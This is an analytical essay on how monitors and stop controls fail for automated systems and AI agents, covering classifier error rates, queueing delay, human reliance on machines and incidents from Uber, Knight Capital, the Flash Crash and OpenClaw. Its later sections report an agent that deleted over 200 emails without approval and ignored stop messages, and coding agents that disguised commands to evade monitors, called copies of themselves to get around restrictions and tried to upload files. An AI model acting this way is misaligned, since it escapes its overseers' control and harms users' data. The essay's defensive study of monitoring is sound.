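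Over roughly the same period, approval of code written by humans in the same projects went down, so reviewers weren't becoming more lenient in general. Yu and colleagues think habit explains the pattern better than well-founded trust, because reviewers who approved more also commented less. But they had no measure of code quality. If the agents improved, it would be reasonable for reviewers to approve more and comment less. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) concludes from interviews that software practitioners may keep approving an agent's requests out of habit, fatigue or the need to get on with the work, rather than growing trust.

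### Mostly false alarms

Even a classifier, which doesn't get bored, can raise mostly false alarms when harmful actions are rare. Suppose that 1 action in 10,000 is harmful and that a monitor has the error rates Anthropic reported for auto mode, missing 17% of harmful actions and flagging 0.4% of harmless ones. In a million actions, it would flag 83 of the 100 harmful ones and about 4,000 of the 999,900 harmless ones. Only 1 in 49 of those roughly 4,080 alarms would be real.

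Catching more of the harmful actions would barely change this ratio. If the monitor missed half as many of them, 1 alarm in 45 would be real, compared with 1 in 25 if it raised half as many false alarms.

In auto mode, most of these alarms go back to the agent, which tries another approach. If they went to a person instead, 98% of the alarms that person reviewed would be false. In similar conditions, people missed 30% of Wolfe's targets. A reviewer with that miss rate would release about 25 of the 83 harmful actions the monitor had caught, so the combined system would stop 58 of the 100.

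The classifier's 17% and 0.4% figures depend on the work it monitors. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested auto mode on 128 deliberately ambiguous requests, such as cancelling a user's old job on a cluster where other jobs had very similar names. Of the unsafe actions, 81% went through. Some of them never reached the classifier, because the agent had edited a file inside the project instead of running a command.

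The classifier did little better on the actions it did examine, blocking 30% of the unsafe ones and 32% of the safe ones. On these tasks, a block was therefore almost no evidence that an action was dangerous. Ji and colleagues stress that their figures aren't comparable with Anthropic's, because they chose cases at the edge of what the user had allowed. They also used a language model to judge which actions were unsafe, although a human checker agreed with it on 44 of 50.

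The machine monitor in the test also showed something like a shift of threshold. When the request concerned a high-impact system, such as a production queue, the monitor became more cautious but no better at telling safe actions from unsafe ones. Misses fell from 88% to 75%, and false alarms rose from 9% to 35%.

### When cases arrive almost as fast as the monitor can judge them

A reviewer who can handle 60 cases an hour might seem to have enough time for 59. But cases don't arrive evenly, and some take longer than others. If arrivals are random and review times vary widely around their average of one minute, the average time from a case's arrival to its verdict is

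T = 1 / (μ − λ)

where μ is the number of cases the reviewer can handle per hour and λ is the number that arrive.

| Arrivals per hour | Share of time busy | Average time to a verdict | Average number of cases present |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 50% | 2 minutes | 1 |
| 54 | 90% | 10 minutes | 9 |
| 59 | 98% | 60 minutes | 59 |

The delay grows so quickly because the reviewer cannot recover idle time, and a burst of cases leaves a backlog that takes long to clear when there is little spare capacity. Steadier review times only partly reduce the delay. If every case took exactly one minute, the average delay at 59 arrivals an hour would still be about 30 minutes. At more than 60 arrivals an hour, the backlog grows for as long as that rate continues.

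This limit applies to both a person and a model on a server, because the formula is the same. It also means that tests can miss how slow a monitor will be in use. A developer who times a single check will measure one minute, even if actions wait an hour for a verdict when many agents share the monitor. At one minute each, the 4,080 alarms in the earlier example would take one reviewer 68 hours.

The reviewers Yu and colleagues studied may have run into this. The median time from code submission to review rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours, while reviewers left fewer comments. They probably didn't spend the extra hours reading. A growing backlog would explain the delay, but so would a change in the time of day when agents submitted code.

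When a machine monitor falls behind, the usual fix is to run another copy. At 59 arrivals an hour, a second monitor working from the same queue would cut the average delay from 60 minutes to about 1.3. A person who falls behind can instead spend less time on each case. Cutting the reading time from one minute to half a minute brings the average delay down to about one minute, slightly less than with a second monitor. A manager who tracked only waiting times would count this as an improvement, even if the shorter reviews missed more problems.

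## Do people stop more slowly when a machine is also supposed to stop?

Adding a second monitor can shorten a queue or catch what the first one misses, but it may also make the first less effective. This risk is clearest when one of the monitors is a person. Someone who knows that a machine will usually stop an action may be slower to stop it themselves, which matters most when the machine fails.

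### Stopping with an unreliable helper

Bissett, Achyutuni and colleagues (2025) tested this with 40 people in *Sharing control with a machine impairs human response inhibition*. They adapted the stop-signal task, in which people must cancel an action already under way, to resemble driving a partly automated car. Bissett explained on the podcast Remaining Human that participants pressed a force-sensitive space bar just hard enough to track something on a screen, much as a driver uses a pedal to hold a speed. They had to stop when the screen turned red.

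In some parts of the experiment, only the participants could stop the action. In others, the researchers told them that an AI agent would usually, but not always, stop it for them, and the agent did so. The important comparison is between stopping alone and stopping when the agent failed, because in both cases the action stopped only if the participant stopped it.

People stopped more slowly when the agent failed than when they worked alone. *Shared control impairs cognitive control* (2025), a short account of the experiment, reports that the slowing was statistically significant. Bissett adds that it was large and that nearly every participant showed it.

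Someone on social media asked whether this slowing was simply to be expected, and Bissett partly agreed. But the researchers had tried to remove the obvious reasons for a slow response. Participants had no phone and nothing to look at except the screen. Their fingers were already on the space bar, and the sensor showed that they were still responding when the signal came. They were slow even though they were performing the task, unlike a passenger in a driverless taxi who would be slow to brake because they were reading messages.

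### Waiting, preparing less or watching the machine

Participants may have waited to see whether the agent would stop the action. If the agent stops nine actions in ten, the person needs to stop only one in ten, so waiting saves effort. But waiting also delays every stop the person does have to make.

Another possibility is that people prepared less to stop because they expected the machine to help. People who expect to stop often can keep the stop command ready. However, the earlier evidence that expecting a signal speeds up stopping is weak, because it comes from the least reliable estimates.

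Divided attention could also contribute if people were watching for both the agent's action and the red screen. In *A dual-task approach to inform the taxonomy of inhibition-related processes* (2023), Bissett, Jones and colleagues had people combine stopping with various second tasks. A shape-matching task slowed their stopping, but the flanker task did not. A second task therefore doesn't always slow stopping, and the agent in the shared-control experiment gave people no extra task.

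Ordinary distraction is an unlikely cause, because people kept tracking the target and so were attending to the screen. They may still have been less prepared for the signal. The experiment is less able to separate this from waiting for the machine to stop, since both predict a slower stop after the screen turns red.

A small change to the task would help show whether people stop more slowly because they wait for the agent or because they prepare less. On some trials, the screen could turn purple instead of red to show that the agent had failed and the person must stop immediately. People would then have nothing to wait for, so any remaining slowness would point to reduced preparation. The researchers would also need to use both colours when people worked alone, because telling two signals apart takes time.

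### A partner who can act

A machine doesn't impair stopping just by being there. In *The impact of humanoid robot's presence on human's cognitive control*, Siri, Abubshait and colleagues (2025) had people do a stop-signal task in the company of a humanoid robot or another person. People were worse at stopping with the human partner but not with the robot, and they even stopped better when they thought the robot was monitoring them.

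Another study varied whether the partner could act. *The bystander effect applies to virtual agents, new psychology research shows* (Dolan, 2026) describes two online experiments by Anh Le, Thomas Burke and Andrew Bayliss. In the first, 123 people had to stop a growing shape before it turned red and they lost many points. They sometimes worked with Bobby, an artificial partner that would stop the shape only if it grew dangerously large. People felt less in control of the outcome when Bobby could act. In the second experiment, with 102 people, Bobby could only watch, and its presence made no difference to how much control people felt.

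The researchers compare this to the bystander effect, in which people are less likely to help in an emergency when others could help instead. That fits the idea that people wait for a capable partner, but feeling less in control doesn't show that they stop more slowly. In the same experiments, people also judged the time between their action and its result to be shorter when Bobby could act, which psychologists usually take as an indirect sign of a stronger sense of control, not a weaker one. *The Sense of Agency in Driving Automation* describes a flight simulator study in which the same measure showed a weaker sense of control as the machine took over more of the task. The indirect measure is therefore hard to interpret, and the shared-control experiment remains the better evidence about stopping.

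### When relying on a machine makes sense

Automation complacency is the tendency to check a machine too little because it usually works. In a 1993 experiment by Raja Parasuraman and colleagues, people who monitored an automated system while doing two other tasks missed many of its failures, particularly if the system had been consistently reliable. When monitoring was their only task, they caught nearly all the failures. Participants in the shared-control experiment had no competing task and still slowed down, so a person can evidently notice every failure and still respond too late.

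Better machines can make the problem worse. In Carscoops' *Self-Driving Tech Was Supposed To Be Safer* (2026), Guy Mangiamele, who directs a company that tests car technology, estimates that Tesla's driver assistance may go 500 or 1,000 miles before it makes a mistake. At an average of 30 mph, that is 17 to 33 hours of driving. A driver who constantly checks the road for that long will nearly always see the car driving correctly.

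People can also rely on a machine that isn't running. Kyle Shanahan, head coach of the San Francisco 49ers, had used the Tesla system for years before he crashed into oncoming traffic. Carscoops reports that he had bent down to pick up a phone, wrongly believing the system was engaged.

Drivers may still be safer with the machine, even if they stop more slowly. Suppose that a person working alone always stops an action in 300 ms. A machine stops it in 100 ms 90% of the time, and when it fails, the person stops the action but now takes 400 ms. The average time to stop falls from 300 to 130 ms.

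| Harm occurs after | Person alone prevents | Person with machine prevents |
|---|---|---|
| 200 ms | 0% | 90% |
| 350 ms | 100% | 90% |
| 450 ms | 100% | 100% |

The machine helps a great deal when harm comes too quickly for any person to prevent. It makes things worse in the middle row, where the person would have stopped in time alone but is now too slow. A developer who measured only the average time to stop would not notice this harm. Bissett says the result is not a reason to take automation out of cars, because machines often stop much faster than people do.

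### How long drivers take to regain control

Taking over a car takes far longer than releasing a key, because the driver may have to look up, put down a phone, find the pedals and work out what is happening. In 2019, Bo Zhang and colleagues combined 129 studies of drivers taking over from automation and found that they took about 2.7 seconds on average. At 45 mph, a car travels nearly 180 feet in that time. Drivers were slower when they had been holding a device or doing a task that took their eyes off the road, and faster when the situation was urgent.

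In a 2017 simulator experiment by Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton, 26 drivers took over in situations that weren't urgent, and their times ranged from about 2 to 26 seconds. A system that gives drivers only the average time will not give many of them enough.

Drivers can have a hand on the wheel before they have regained full control. In a 2014 simulator study by Natasha Merat and colleagues, drivers needed about 35 to 40 seconds to steer steadily again. In an experiment with a Stanford test car, described by R&D World, drivers also steered differently for a time after taking over, but they did not leave the road.

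Most of these experiments gave drivers a signal to take over. If the machine doesn't detect that it is failing, the driver has to notice the danger first, and the measured times don't include that step.

### The Uber crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber's software was driving, with a human operator behind the wheel to supervise it. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the crash from the car's records in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

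| Seconds before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| 6 | The operator looked down |
| 5.6 | The software first detected Herzberg, as a vehicle |
| 5.2 to 1.5 | It reclassified her repeatedly as a vehicle, a bicycle or an unknown object |
| 1.2 | It recognised an emergency and suppressed braking for one second |
| About 1 | The operator looked up |
| 0.2 | The software sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown |
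| 0.02 | The operator began to steer |

The car hit Herzberg at 39 mph, and the operator braked 0.7 seconds later.

The software tracked Herzberg for more than four seconds without recognising the danger. Each time it reclassified her, it discarded the record of her movements, so it kept predicting that she would stay still or travel along the next lane. Its designers had not allowed for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk.

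Uber had added the one-second delay because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake or swerve violently. During that second, the software was supposed to check the hazard and look for another path, or the operator was supposed to take over. But the software didn't alert the operator when the delay began.

The car covered most of the remaining distance to Herzberg during the delay. Based on the recorded speeds, it was about 73 feet from her when the software detected the emergency and about 12 feet away when the delay ended. Police estimated that the car could brake at 0.92 g on that road, which would stop it from 43 mph in about 68 feet if the brakes took full effect at once. But brakes take time to reach full force, and Uber had limited how hard and how suddenly the software could brake, so removing the delay alone might only have reduced the impact speed.

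Volvo, the car's manufacturer, had also fitted it with a braking system, which switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies, and the brakes had no way to prioritize conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements, assuming the system's sensors worked perfectly. The system would have warned the driver 2.5 seconds before impact and started braking 1.4 seconds before. It avoided the collision in 17 of the simulations and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three.

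The operator's phone was streaming a television show throughout the trip. While the car was moving on public roads, the operator spent 34% of the time looking down towards the phone. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid Herzberg or reduce the force of the impact, and it named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause.

The rest of the system also did little to help. Earlier on the same trip, the software had sounded an alert that it was disengaging, and the operator took control 3 seconds later. If the operator had needed 3 seconds again, even an alert when the software recognised the emergency would have come too late, since only 1.2 seconds remained. The design therefore depended on the operator seeing the danger before the software recognised it.

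### How each layer relied on another

Uber's engineers could accept a delay before braking because they expected the operator to handle emergencies. The operator had completed the route 73 times with the software driving and apparently expected it to drive safely. The NTSB calls such prolonged distraction a typical effect of automation complacency. The case can't prove that automation caused the distraction, since people also look at their phones in ordinary cars, but few drivers could watch a show for that long while steering.

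Uber had removed or barely used other layers of protection. It originally put two operators in each car but, according to Fortune (2019), switched to a single operator less than five months before the crash. A tablet had simplified the monitoring, but the NTSB found that removing the second operator still gave the remaining one more to do and took away a safeguard. Each car also had a camera facing the operator. Supervisors could have used the recordings to check whether operators were watching the road, but they rarely did.

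The software, the operator, Volvo's automatic braking system and the supervisors were all supposed to protect Herzberg. But the software relied on the operator to intervene, the operator was looking at a phone, the braking system was off, and nobody was checking on the operator. Counting these safeguards would have greatly overstated how safe the car was. After the crash, Uber put a second operator back in its cars, started monitoring operators' attention in real time, and found a way to keep Volvo's warning and braking systems on.

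### The arithmetic of two layers

Suppose that two monitors check every action in turn, and either can stop it. The share of harmful actions that gets past both is

P(both miss) = m₁ × q

where m₁ is the share that the first monitor misses, and q is the share of those that the second misses too.

Two monitors that each miss 10% of harmful actions together miss 1% if their errors are independent. If the second monitor misses 40% of what the first lets through, the pair misses 0.10 × 0.40, or 4%. That is four times as many as the developer expected, though still fewer than the first monitor would miss alone.

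q can be high because the monitors' errors are correlated, so that the actions the first one misses are also hard for the second, or because the second checks less carefully when it relies on the first. To find out which, a developer can have the second monitor rejudge the actions that the first missed, this time as the only check. If it still misses 40%, the errors are correlated, and the second monitor may need different information. If it now misses only 10%, it was relying on the first. With human reviewers, the developer should use different people for the two tests, so that nobody remembers the answers.

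Reliance on the classifier could also undermine the earlier estimate that Anthropic's classifier and paid testers together would stop slightly more dangerous commands than the classifier alone. That estimate assumes the testers would have read the commands just as carefully if they had known about the classifier.

The formula also shows that a second layer can do harm only if adding it makes the first monitor worse. Otherwise, the pair can't miss more than the first monitor does alone. Something like this happened in Tempe, where Volvo's braking was switched off because Uber's software took over the driving.

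### Can AI monitors rely on each other?

A fixed AI model will judge an action much as it did before if it receives the same input, so it doesn't become less careful over an afternoon as another model catches its mistakes. But a second check can change the model's input, threshold or training.

If developers tell the monitor that a person will review whatever it approves, it might reasonably treat this as a reason to let doubtful actions through. It might also ignore the information. In a study by Khullar and colleagues, models mostly ignored being told that they had written the code they were rating.

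If adding a second check changes how readily the first one blocks, the direction of the change should depend on what the second one reviews. Auto mode's fast stage can block when in doubt because the slow stage reviews its blocks. If the second check reviewed only approved commands, the first could reasonably allow commands when in doubt. Being lenient because there is a second check becomes a problem when that check is weaker than its designers think.

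A team can make the same mistake when it sets a threshold. Take the monitor from the earlier example, which misses 7% of harmful actions and blocks 7% of harmless ones. Its developers add a second monitor and raise the first one's threshold, so that the first blocks only 1.3% of harmless actions but misses 22% of harmful ones. If the second monitor misses 10% of the harmful actions that get past the first, the pair misses about 2% of all harmful actions. If it misses 40%, the pair misses about 9%, which is worse than the first monitor alone at its original threshold. The worse result comes from the developers' decision to rely on the second monitor without measuring how well it does on the actions that get past the first.

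Training can produce this effect without anyone deciding on it. Suppose developers retrain the first monitor on user complaints. Users will complain about its false alarms, which interrupt their work, but not about the misses that the second monitor catches, because those do no damage. Retraining will then gradually make the first monitor more lenient, and the system will depend increasingly on the second.

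The shared-control experiment tested people, so it can't show how often any of this happens in AI systems. Developers can test a monitor's response to instructions directly by giving it the same harmful and harmless actions twice, once after telling it that another check will follow and once after telling it that its decision is final. They need to count both the harmful actions it misses and the harmless ones it blocks. If the monitor misses more harmful actions but also blocks fewer harmless ones when it expects another check, its threshold may have shifted, and developers can adjust that. If it misses more harmful actions and blocks just as many harmless ones, it has become worse at telling them apart.

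## What happened when automated systems acted faster than anyone could stop them?

In real accidents, several things often go wrong together, whereas experimenters can make a stop fail in one way at a time. Two well-documented examples come from financial markets, where software acted faster than people could follow long before AI agents existed. A more recent example involves an AI agent and an email inbox.

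### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

Knight Capital, a US trading firm, lost more than $460 million after its software sent unwanted orders to the stock market for about 45 minutes. The main source is *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order by the US Securities and Exchange Commission.

The trouble began with an old feature called Power Peg in Knight's order router, which split each customer's order into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. Power Peg counted the shares traded so far and stopped when the customer's order was complete. Knight stopped using the feature in 2003 but left it in the program. In 2005, the firm moved the counter to another part of the program without testing whether Power Peg still worked. In July 2012, Knight added new code that reused Power Peg's switch. On any server without the new code, the switch would turn on Power Peg, which would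 no longer stop when the customer's order was complete.

| Time (Eastern) | What happened |
|---|---|
| From 27 July | Knight installed the new code in stages, and a technician missed one of the eight servers |
| 8:01 | An internal system began emailing staff about a "Power Peg disabled" error, and sent 97 such emails before the market opened |
| 9:30 | The market opened, and the eighth server began sending orders without end |
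| Next 45 minutes | Engineers looked for the fault while the router kept trading, and one attempted repair made things worse |
| About 10:15 | Knight stopped the orders |

No one at Knight tried to stop the system before the market opened. The emails named both the router and the old feature, but Knight had not designed them as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them.

Knight took 45 minutes after the market opened to stop its router, losing an average of about $10 million a minute. The router averaged about 1,500 trades a second, so nobody could have reviewed them one by one. But senior staff saw large positions building up right at the opening, so most of the 45 minutes seems to have been spent working out what was wrong. Knight had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect a malfunctioning system from the market.

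One attempted repair was to remove the new code from the seven servers that had it. This caused the switch to turn on Power Peg on those servers too, although undoing the latest change is often sensible. Repairing the system required a correct diagnosis, but disconnecting the router would have worked whatever the cause.

Knight had a limit of $2 million on the account where the unwanted positions collected, but no software enforced it. The final positions came to about $6.65 billion. If they had grown steadily, they would have passed the limit in about a second. Enforcing a limit that low might have interrupted trading on ordinary busy days, but enforcing even one a hundred times higher would probably have stopped the router within minutes.

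Instead, the firm relied on people watching a screen that showed positions only after the trades had happened, didn't display the limits, and raised no alerts. The screen also fell behind during heavy trading, when staff most needed it to be accurate.

Knight paid $12 million to settle the case without admitting or denying the findings. The SEC (2013) describes the case as its first enforcement action under a rule on brokers' access to markets. Because an order like this focuses on the controls a firm lacked, it is more useful for understanding how the failure happened than for comparing Knight with its competitors.

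### The Flash Crash, 6 May 2010

On 6 May 2010, US share prices collapsed and recovered within about 36 minutes. In the official report, staff of the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission traced the start to the E-mini, a futures contract that follows the S&P 500 index of large US companies. *The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2010) quotes the report's timeline at length.

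| Time (Eastern) | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2:32 | A mutual fund company started a program to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion |
| 2:32 to 2:45 | The program sold about 35,000 contracts, and the E-mini fell 5.1% |
| 2:45:28 | Offers to buy had shrunk to less than 1% of their level that morning, and the exchange's software paused trading |
| 2:45:33 | Trading resumed, and the price steadied and then rose |
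| 3:08 | The E-mini was back near its earlier price |

The selling program aimed for 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. During the crash, volume per minute rose to nearly eight times its earlier level, so the program tried to sell more just as buyers were disappearing.

Kirilenko and colleagues explain how the pause works in the published version of their study. Many traders leave standing orders to sell if the price drops below a certain level, and each sale can push the price low enough to trigger the next. If a chain of these orders would move the E-mini by more than 6 index points, about half a percent at the time, the exchange stops executing trades for five seconds, though traders can still enter, change or cancel orders. An auction then sets a new starting price.

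The pause took effect immediately and required no change to the selling program, because it acted on the system that matched buyers with sellers. According to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*, the program kept selling until 2:51, while the price was already rising. The recovery therefore didn't depend on stopping the program.

However, the pause came only after the price had been falling for 13 minutes, because a rule that looks for sudden jumps can miss a long slide made up of small steps. The pause also covered only the futures contract, and some individual stocks and funds kept falling after it. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades took place at prices at least 60% away from their 2:40 levels.

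In its response to the official report, the exchange argued that the five-second pause gave traders time to place the orders that led to the rally (quoted in the blog Misunderstood Finance, 2010). The exchange was judging its own safeguard, but an advisory committee also thought the pause had worked well. FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash* adds that the committee thought five seconds could be too short after major news. That seems right, since five seconds is enough for a trading program to send new orders but hardly enough for a person to find out whether a price has fallen for a good reason.

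The causes of the crash are still in dispute. The official report attributes it to the large sale and other trading programs' reactions to it. Kirilenko and colleagues concluded in 2014 that high-frequency traders, whose programs trade within fractions of a second, did not cause the crash but made it worse by trading ahead of slower participants. The data company Nanex argued that the selling program never placed orders that would execute immediately, which would make it a less likely cause, but Menkveld and Yueshen found that half of its orders were of that kind.

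### Summer Yue's inbox, February 2026

In February 2026, Summer Yue, the director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, asked the open-source agent OpenClaw to suggest which of her emails to archive or delete, and told it not to act until she approved. Willison (2026) reproduces her account and describes her screenshot of the conversation.

| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| Earlier weeks | The agent followed the instruction on a small test inbox |
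| Before 6:00 pm | Yue's real inbox was so large that the software condensed the conversation, which removed the instruction, and the agent began deleting emails |
| 6:00 pm | Yue asked the agent what it was doing |
| 6:01 to 6:03 pm | Yue sent three messages telling it to stop, but it kept running commands |
| Afterwards | Yue ran to the computer that hosted the agent and stopped it there |

The agent deleted more than 200 emails, according to TechBriefly's *OpenClaw AI agent ignores instructions, wipes 200 emails for Meta director* (2026). Two overrides failed. The agent never paused for approval because it no longer had the instruction to do so, and the stop messages Yue then sent had no effect.

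All of this comes from Yue's own account, including the explanation that condensing the conversation removed the instruction. That explanation is plausible, since auto mode's classifier can lose instructions in the same way. The screenshot is stronger evidence that the messages failed, because it shows commands continuing after them.

### Why a message is a weaker stop

Like the supervisor in Norman and Shallice's theory, a message to an agent cannot directly block an action. It takes effect only if the policy reads it and acts on it. According to OpenClaw's documentation from mid-2026, commands already running finish first, and the model receives a new message just before its next decision. If a single command deletes emails in a loop, it can empty the inbox before the model receives the message. Even if the message arrives in time, the model may keep deleting emails, because the message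 is only one part of a long conversation that also contains the goal of clearing the inbox.

Ending the agent's process on the host computer doesn't depend on the policy, because the operating system stops the program. When the policy is faulty, this is also safer than sending the agent a message, which relies on the faulty policy to correct itself.

OpenClaw already had a stop that bypassed the model, but Yue's messages probably didn't trigger it. OpenClaw's *fix(auto-reply): expand standalone stop phrases* shows that the documented options had been the command `/stop` or a single word such as "stop" or "abort". Yue had written "Do not do that", "Stop don't do anything" and "STOP OPENCLAW". About two days after her post, OpenClaw (2026) released a version that recognised more phrases, including "STOP OPENCLAW!!!". The release notes don't mention Yue, but all three of her messages appear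 in the later list in OpenClaw's *Chat commands, aborting tasks, and stopping a run*.

The phrase still has to be the whole message. "Please stop" ends the run, but "please stop deleting my emails" would presumably go to the model as an ordinary message. Strict matching prevents false alarms when a user writes something like "stop including newsletters in the summary" and wants the agent to carry on. But a looser rule might be worth the extra interruptions, because a missed stop request could let the agent delete someone's inbox.

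Other products give users a separate control, so the system doesn't have to interpret a sentence. In Replit's *Message Queue*, queued messages normally wait until the agent finishes its turn, but a Stop button interrupts the agent. In GitHub's *Cancel and roll back*, the Esc key is for gradual intervention and Ctrl+C is a hard stop.

Even a stop that bypasses the model may not end everything the agent has started. According to OpenClaw's documentation, users should ask the agent to end background programs, so stopping those programs depends on the policy again. Developers who test a stop control should check that the commands have ended, not just that the agent has stopped replying.

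### Reviewing the work within half an hour

In March 2026, OpenAI's *How we monitor internal coding agents* described a monitor that reviews the company's internal coding agents after they act. The monitor, then GPT-5.4 Thinking, covered 99.9% of the agents' traffic, and more serious cases went to a person within 30 minutes. It had caught agents disguising commands to get past other monitors, calling other copies of themselves to avoid restrictions, and trying to upload files to the public internet. It had found no real cases of sabotage or scheming.

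Such a review would have come too late to prevent any of the three accidents. At Knight's average rate, 30 minutes of trading cost about $300 million. The Flash Crash took 36 minutes, and Yue sent all three stop messages within about two minutes. The half hour is counted from the end of the session, so the delay between a harmful action and its review can be much longer. If an agent works for eight hours and does something harmful in the first hour, the review comes at least seven hours later.

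The review can still limit the damage when harm takes time to develop. If an agent uploads a file that contains passwords, for example, a reviewer can have the file removed and the passwords changed before anyone uses them.

It can also prevent the next failure. If someone at Knight had reviewed the first email within 30 minutes, the firm would have had about an hour to find the fault before the market opened. But people can learn too little from a warning. In October 2011, Knight had lost nearly $7.5 million because one of its trading desks used test data by mistake. The firm changed that system and added an item to a checklist, but according to the SEC it didn't consider whether other systems could also send erroneous orders. OpenClaw's new stop phrases are similarly narrow. They help users who type them, but they don't stop the software from losing an instruction.

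It is less certain that later review deters AI agents. People behave more carefully if they expect someone to check their work, because they care what happens to them afterwards. OpenAI's account suggests that its agents mostly misbehave to complete the current task, and its author agreed with a commenter that their goals seem short-sighted. An agent that pursues only the current task has little reason to behave differently because of a later review. One that anticipates the review might hide its actions instead, as the agents that disguised their commands did. OpenAI could get an effect like deterrence by using the cases it catches to improve training, but that is a form of learning.

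These benefits all depend on the monitor noticing the problem. OpenAI reported that its monitor flagged everything employees had reported on their own, along with other cases. One commenter pointed out that this is a fairly easy test, because employees report what they happen to notice. Attacks designed to escape the monitor would be a harder test, and the author replied that testing against them was a high priority.

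### What single cases show about frequency and cause

A single case can show that a failure is possible, but not how common it is. Yue's story would have spread just as widely if agents had already cleaned up a million inboxes safely. Her job as a director of alignment probably helped it spread. OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026) is an entry in a database of AI incidents, and such databases can't show how common failures are either. The number of entries could double because there are more accidents per agent, more agents in use or just more reporting.

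OpenAI monitors nearly all sessions, so it can calculate a rate from the number it reviewed and the number it flagged. But that rate includes only the problems the monitor catches. The unmonitored sessions, less than 0.1% of the traffic, come mainly from bespoke or local setups, where problems may well be more or less common than in the rest.

Causes are also hard to establish from one case. At Knight, a check of the installation by a second person, a response to the emails, or a retest of Power Peg in 2005 could have prevented the losses. The SEC's order makes a good case that the lack of each mattered that day, but it can't show which of these steps would prevent the most failures at other firms.

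It is hard to tell whether the pause in trading caused prices to rebound in the Flash Crash, because a pause comes only when prices are moving violently, and prices that have just plunged may rebound anyway. Researchers can't rerun that afternoon without the pause, but they could compare many occasions when a pause was triggered with others when the price stopped just short of the limit.

Such questions are easier to answer for software because developers can repeat the events. They could run an agent many times on copies of the same large inbox, with and without condensing the conversation, and count how often it deletes emails without approval. They could then send stop messages during the deletions and record whether the model received each message before issuing its next command. Like the zero-delay test for monitors, this would show whether delivering the messages faster would help or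 whether the stop would have to bypass the model.

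## How can a system give a slow monitor enough time?

A policy can give a slow monitor more time by pausing when something unusual happens, or by acting more slowly all along in case something does. People do both in stop-signal experiments, and engineers have built both into robots.

### Pausing before deciding

In most stop-signal experiments, every extra signal means stop, but a driver who sees something move at the edge of the road needs time to work out whether to brake. According to the pause-then-cancel model, any salient event quickly suppresses movement throughout the body, before the brain has determined whether stopping is necessary. A slower process then either cancels the action under way or lets it continue.

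Schmidt and Berke published the model for rats in 2017, and Diesburg and Wessel adapted it to people in 2021. *Common and unique neurophysiological signatures for the stopping and revising of actions* attributes part of the model's appeal to its two stages, which could explain why researchers had found several signs of stopping in the brain and muscles at different times after the signal.

Tatz, Soh and Wessel (2021), in *Common and Unique Inhibitory Control Signatures of Action-Stopping and Attentional Capture*, tested the model by adding signals that people had to ignore. Participants responded to an arrow, which changed colour partway through a third of the trials. One colour meant stop and the other meant carry on. In the first experiment, 28 people responded with their feet while the researchers used magnetic pulses to the brain to measure how ready a hand muscle was to move. At 150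 ms after the colour change, readiness had dropped about equally for both colours. By 175 ms, it had dropped further after stop signals.

In the second experiment, 20 people responded with their fingers. Muscle activity began to fall about 140 ms after either a stop signal or a signal to ignore. It recovered from about 200 ms after a signal to ignore, and kept falling if the person stopped. Software that analysed the brain recordings could not distinguish successful stops from ignored signals until 180 ms. The early suppression was stronger when people managed to stop than when they failed, so it seems to help with stopping even though it isn't specific to stopping.

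The pause delays responses that should go ahead. After signals they were meant to ignore, people responded 65 ms more slowly in the first experiment and 49 ms more slowly in the second. In the first, they also failed to respond after 5.5% of these signals, compared with 1.3% of ordinary trials.

People who expect stop signals may treat every signal as a possible stop signal, and 38 of the 48 participants seemed to stop first, then work out what the signal meant. Tatz and colleagues reply that other studies found similar suppression after surprising events in tasks that involved no stopping.

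### Is there a second stage?

Ray Chaudhuri, Long and Hannah (2025), in *Global Motor System Suppression as the Primary Mechanism of Human Action Stopping*, argue that the first stage can stop a movement by itself. They reanalysed muscle recordings from 17 people in a keypress task and found that the muscle went quiet before the SSRT. This is also before the usual onset of the brain wave that supporters of the model take as the sign of cancelling.

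In a new experiment in which 20 people moved a computer mouse with their whole arm, the suppression lasted at least until the muscle driving the movement had switched off. If the arm was already moving, the suppression ended in time for the opposing muscle to brake it. Ray Chaudhuri and colleagues add that the rat model is based on activity in the subthalamic nucleus within about 15 ms of the stop signal, whereas in people and monkeys this activity usually appears closer to the moment of stopping.

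Other evidence counts against a separate cancelling process. In *Examining motor evidence for the pause-then-cancel model of action-stopping*, Tatz, Carlson and colleagues (2024) acknowledge that researchers had found few, if any, signs of one in the motor system. Weber and colleagues conclude that muscle recordings mostly suggest a single mechanism.

But every extra signal in Ray Chaudhuri's two experiments meant stop, so the suppression could continue uninterrupted. When some signals are false alarms, something has to determine whether the suppression continues or lifts. That may be a second inhibitory process or just a decision about the first one. Either way, people begin to hold back before they know whether they need to, and engineers can copy this order without settling which explanation is right.

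### Slowing down in advance

A pause requires some sign that the situation has changed, but people can also prepare before any sign appears, which psychologists call proactive control. *A neurocomputational theory of action regulation predicts motor behavior in neurotypical individuals* reports that people respond more slowly when they anticipate a stop signal. In the paper's computer model, the mechanism that pauses actions is active from the start of the trial, so the planned movement takes longer to reach the threshold for action.

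In some tasks, people almost have to delay their responses to be able to stop them. Weber and colleagues note that young adults need about 200 to 230 ms to press a button when only one response is possible. A stop signal takes about 160 ms to affect the muscle, so it would have to appear within the first 40 to 70 ms to prevent the press.

The usual tracking procedure can make the slowing worse. It delays the stop signal further after each successful stop, so someone who waits for the signal has to wait longer and longer. Tatz and colleagues replaced eight participants in their first experiment because their average delay had risen above 500 ms in at least one block, probably because they were waiting for the signal. The average delay among the participants they kept was 205 ms.

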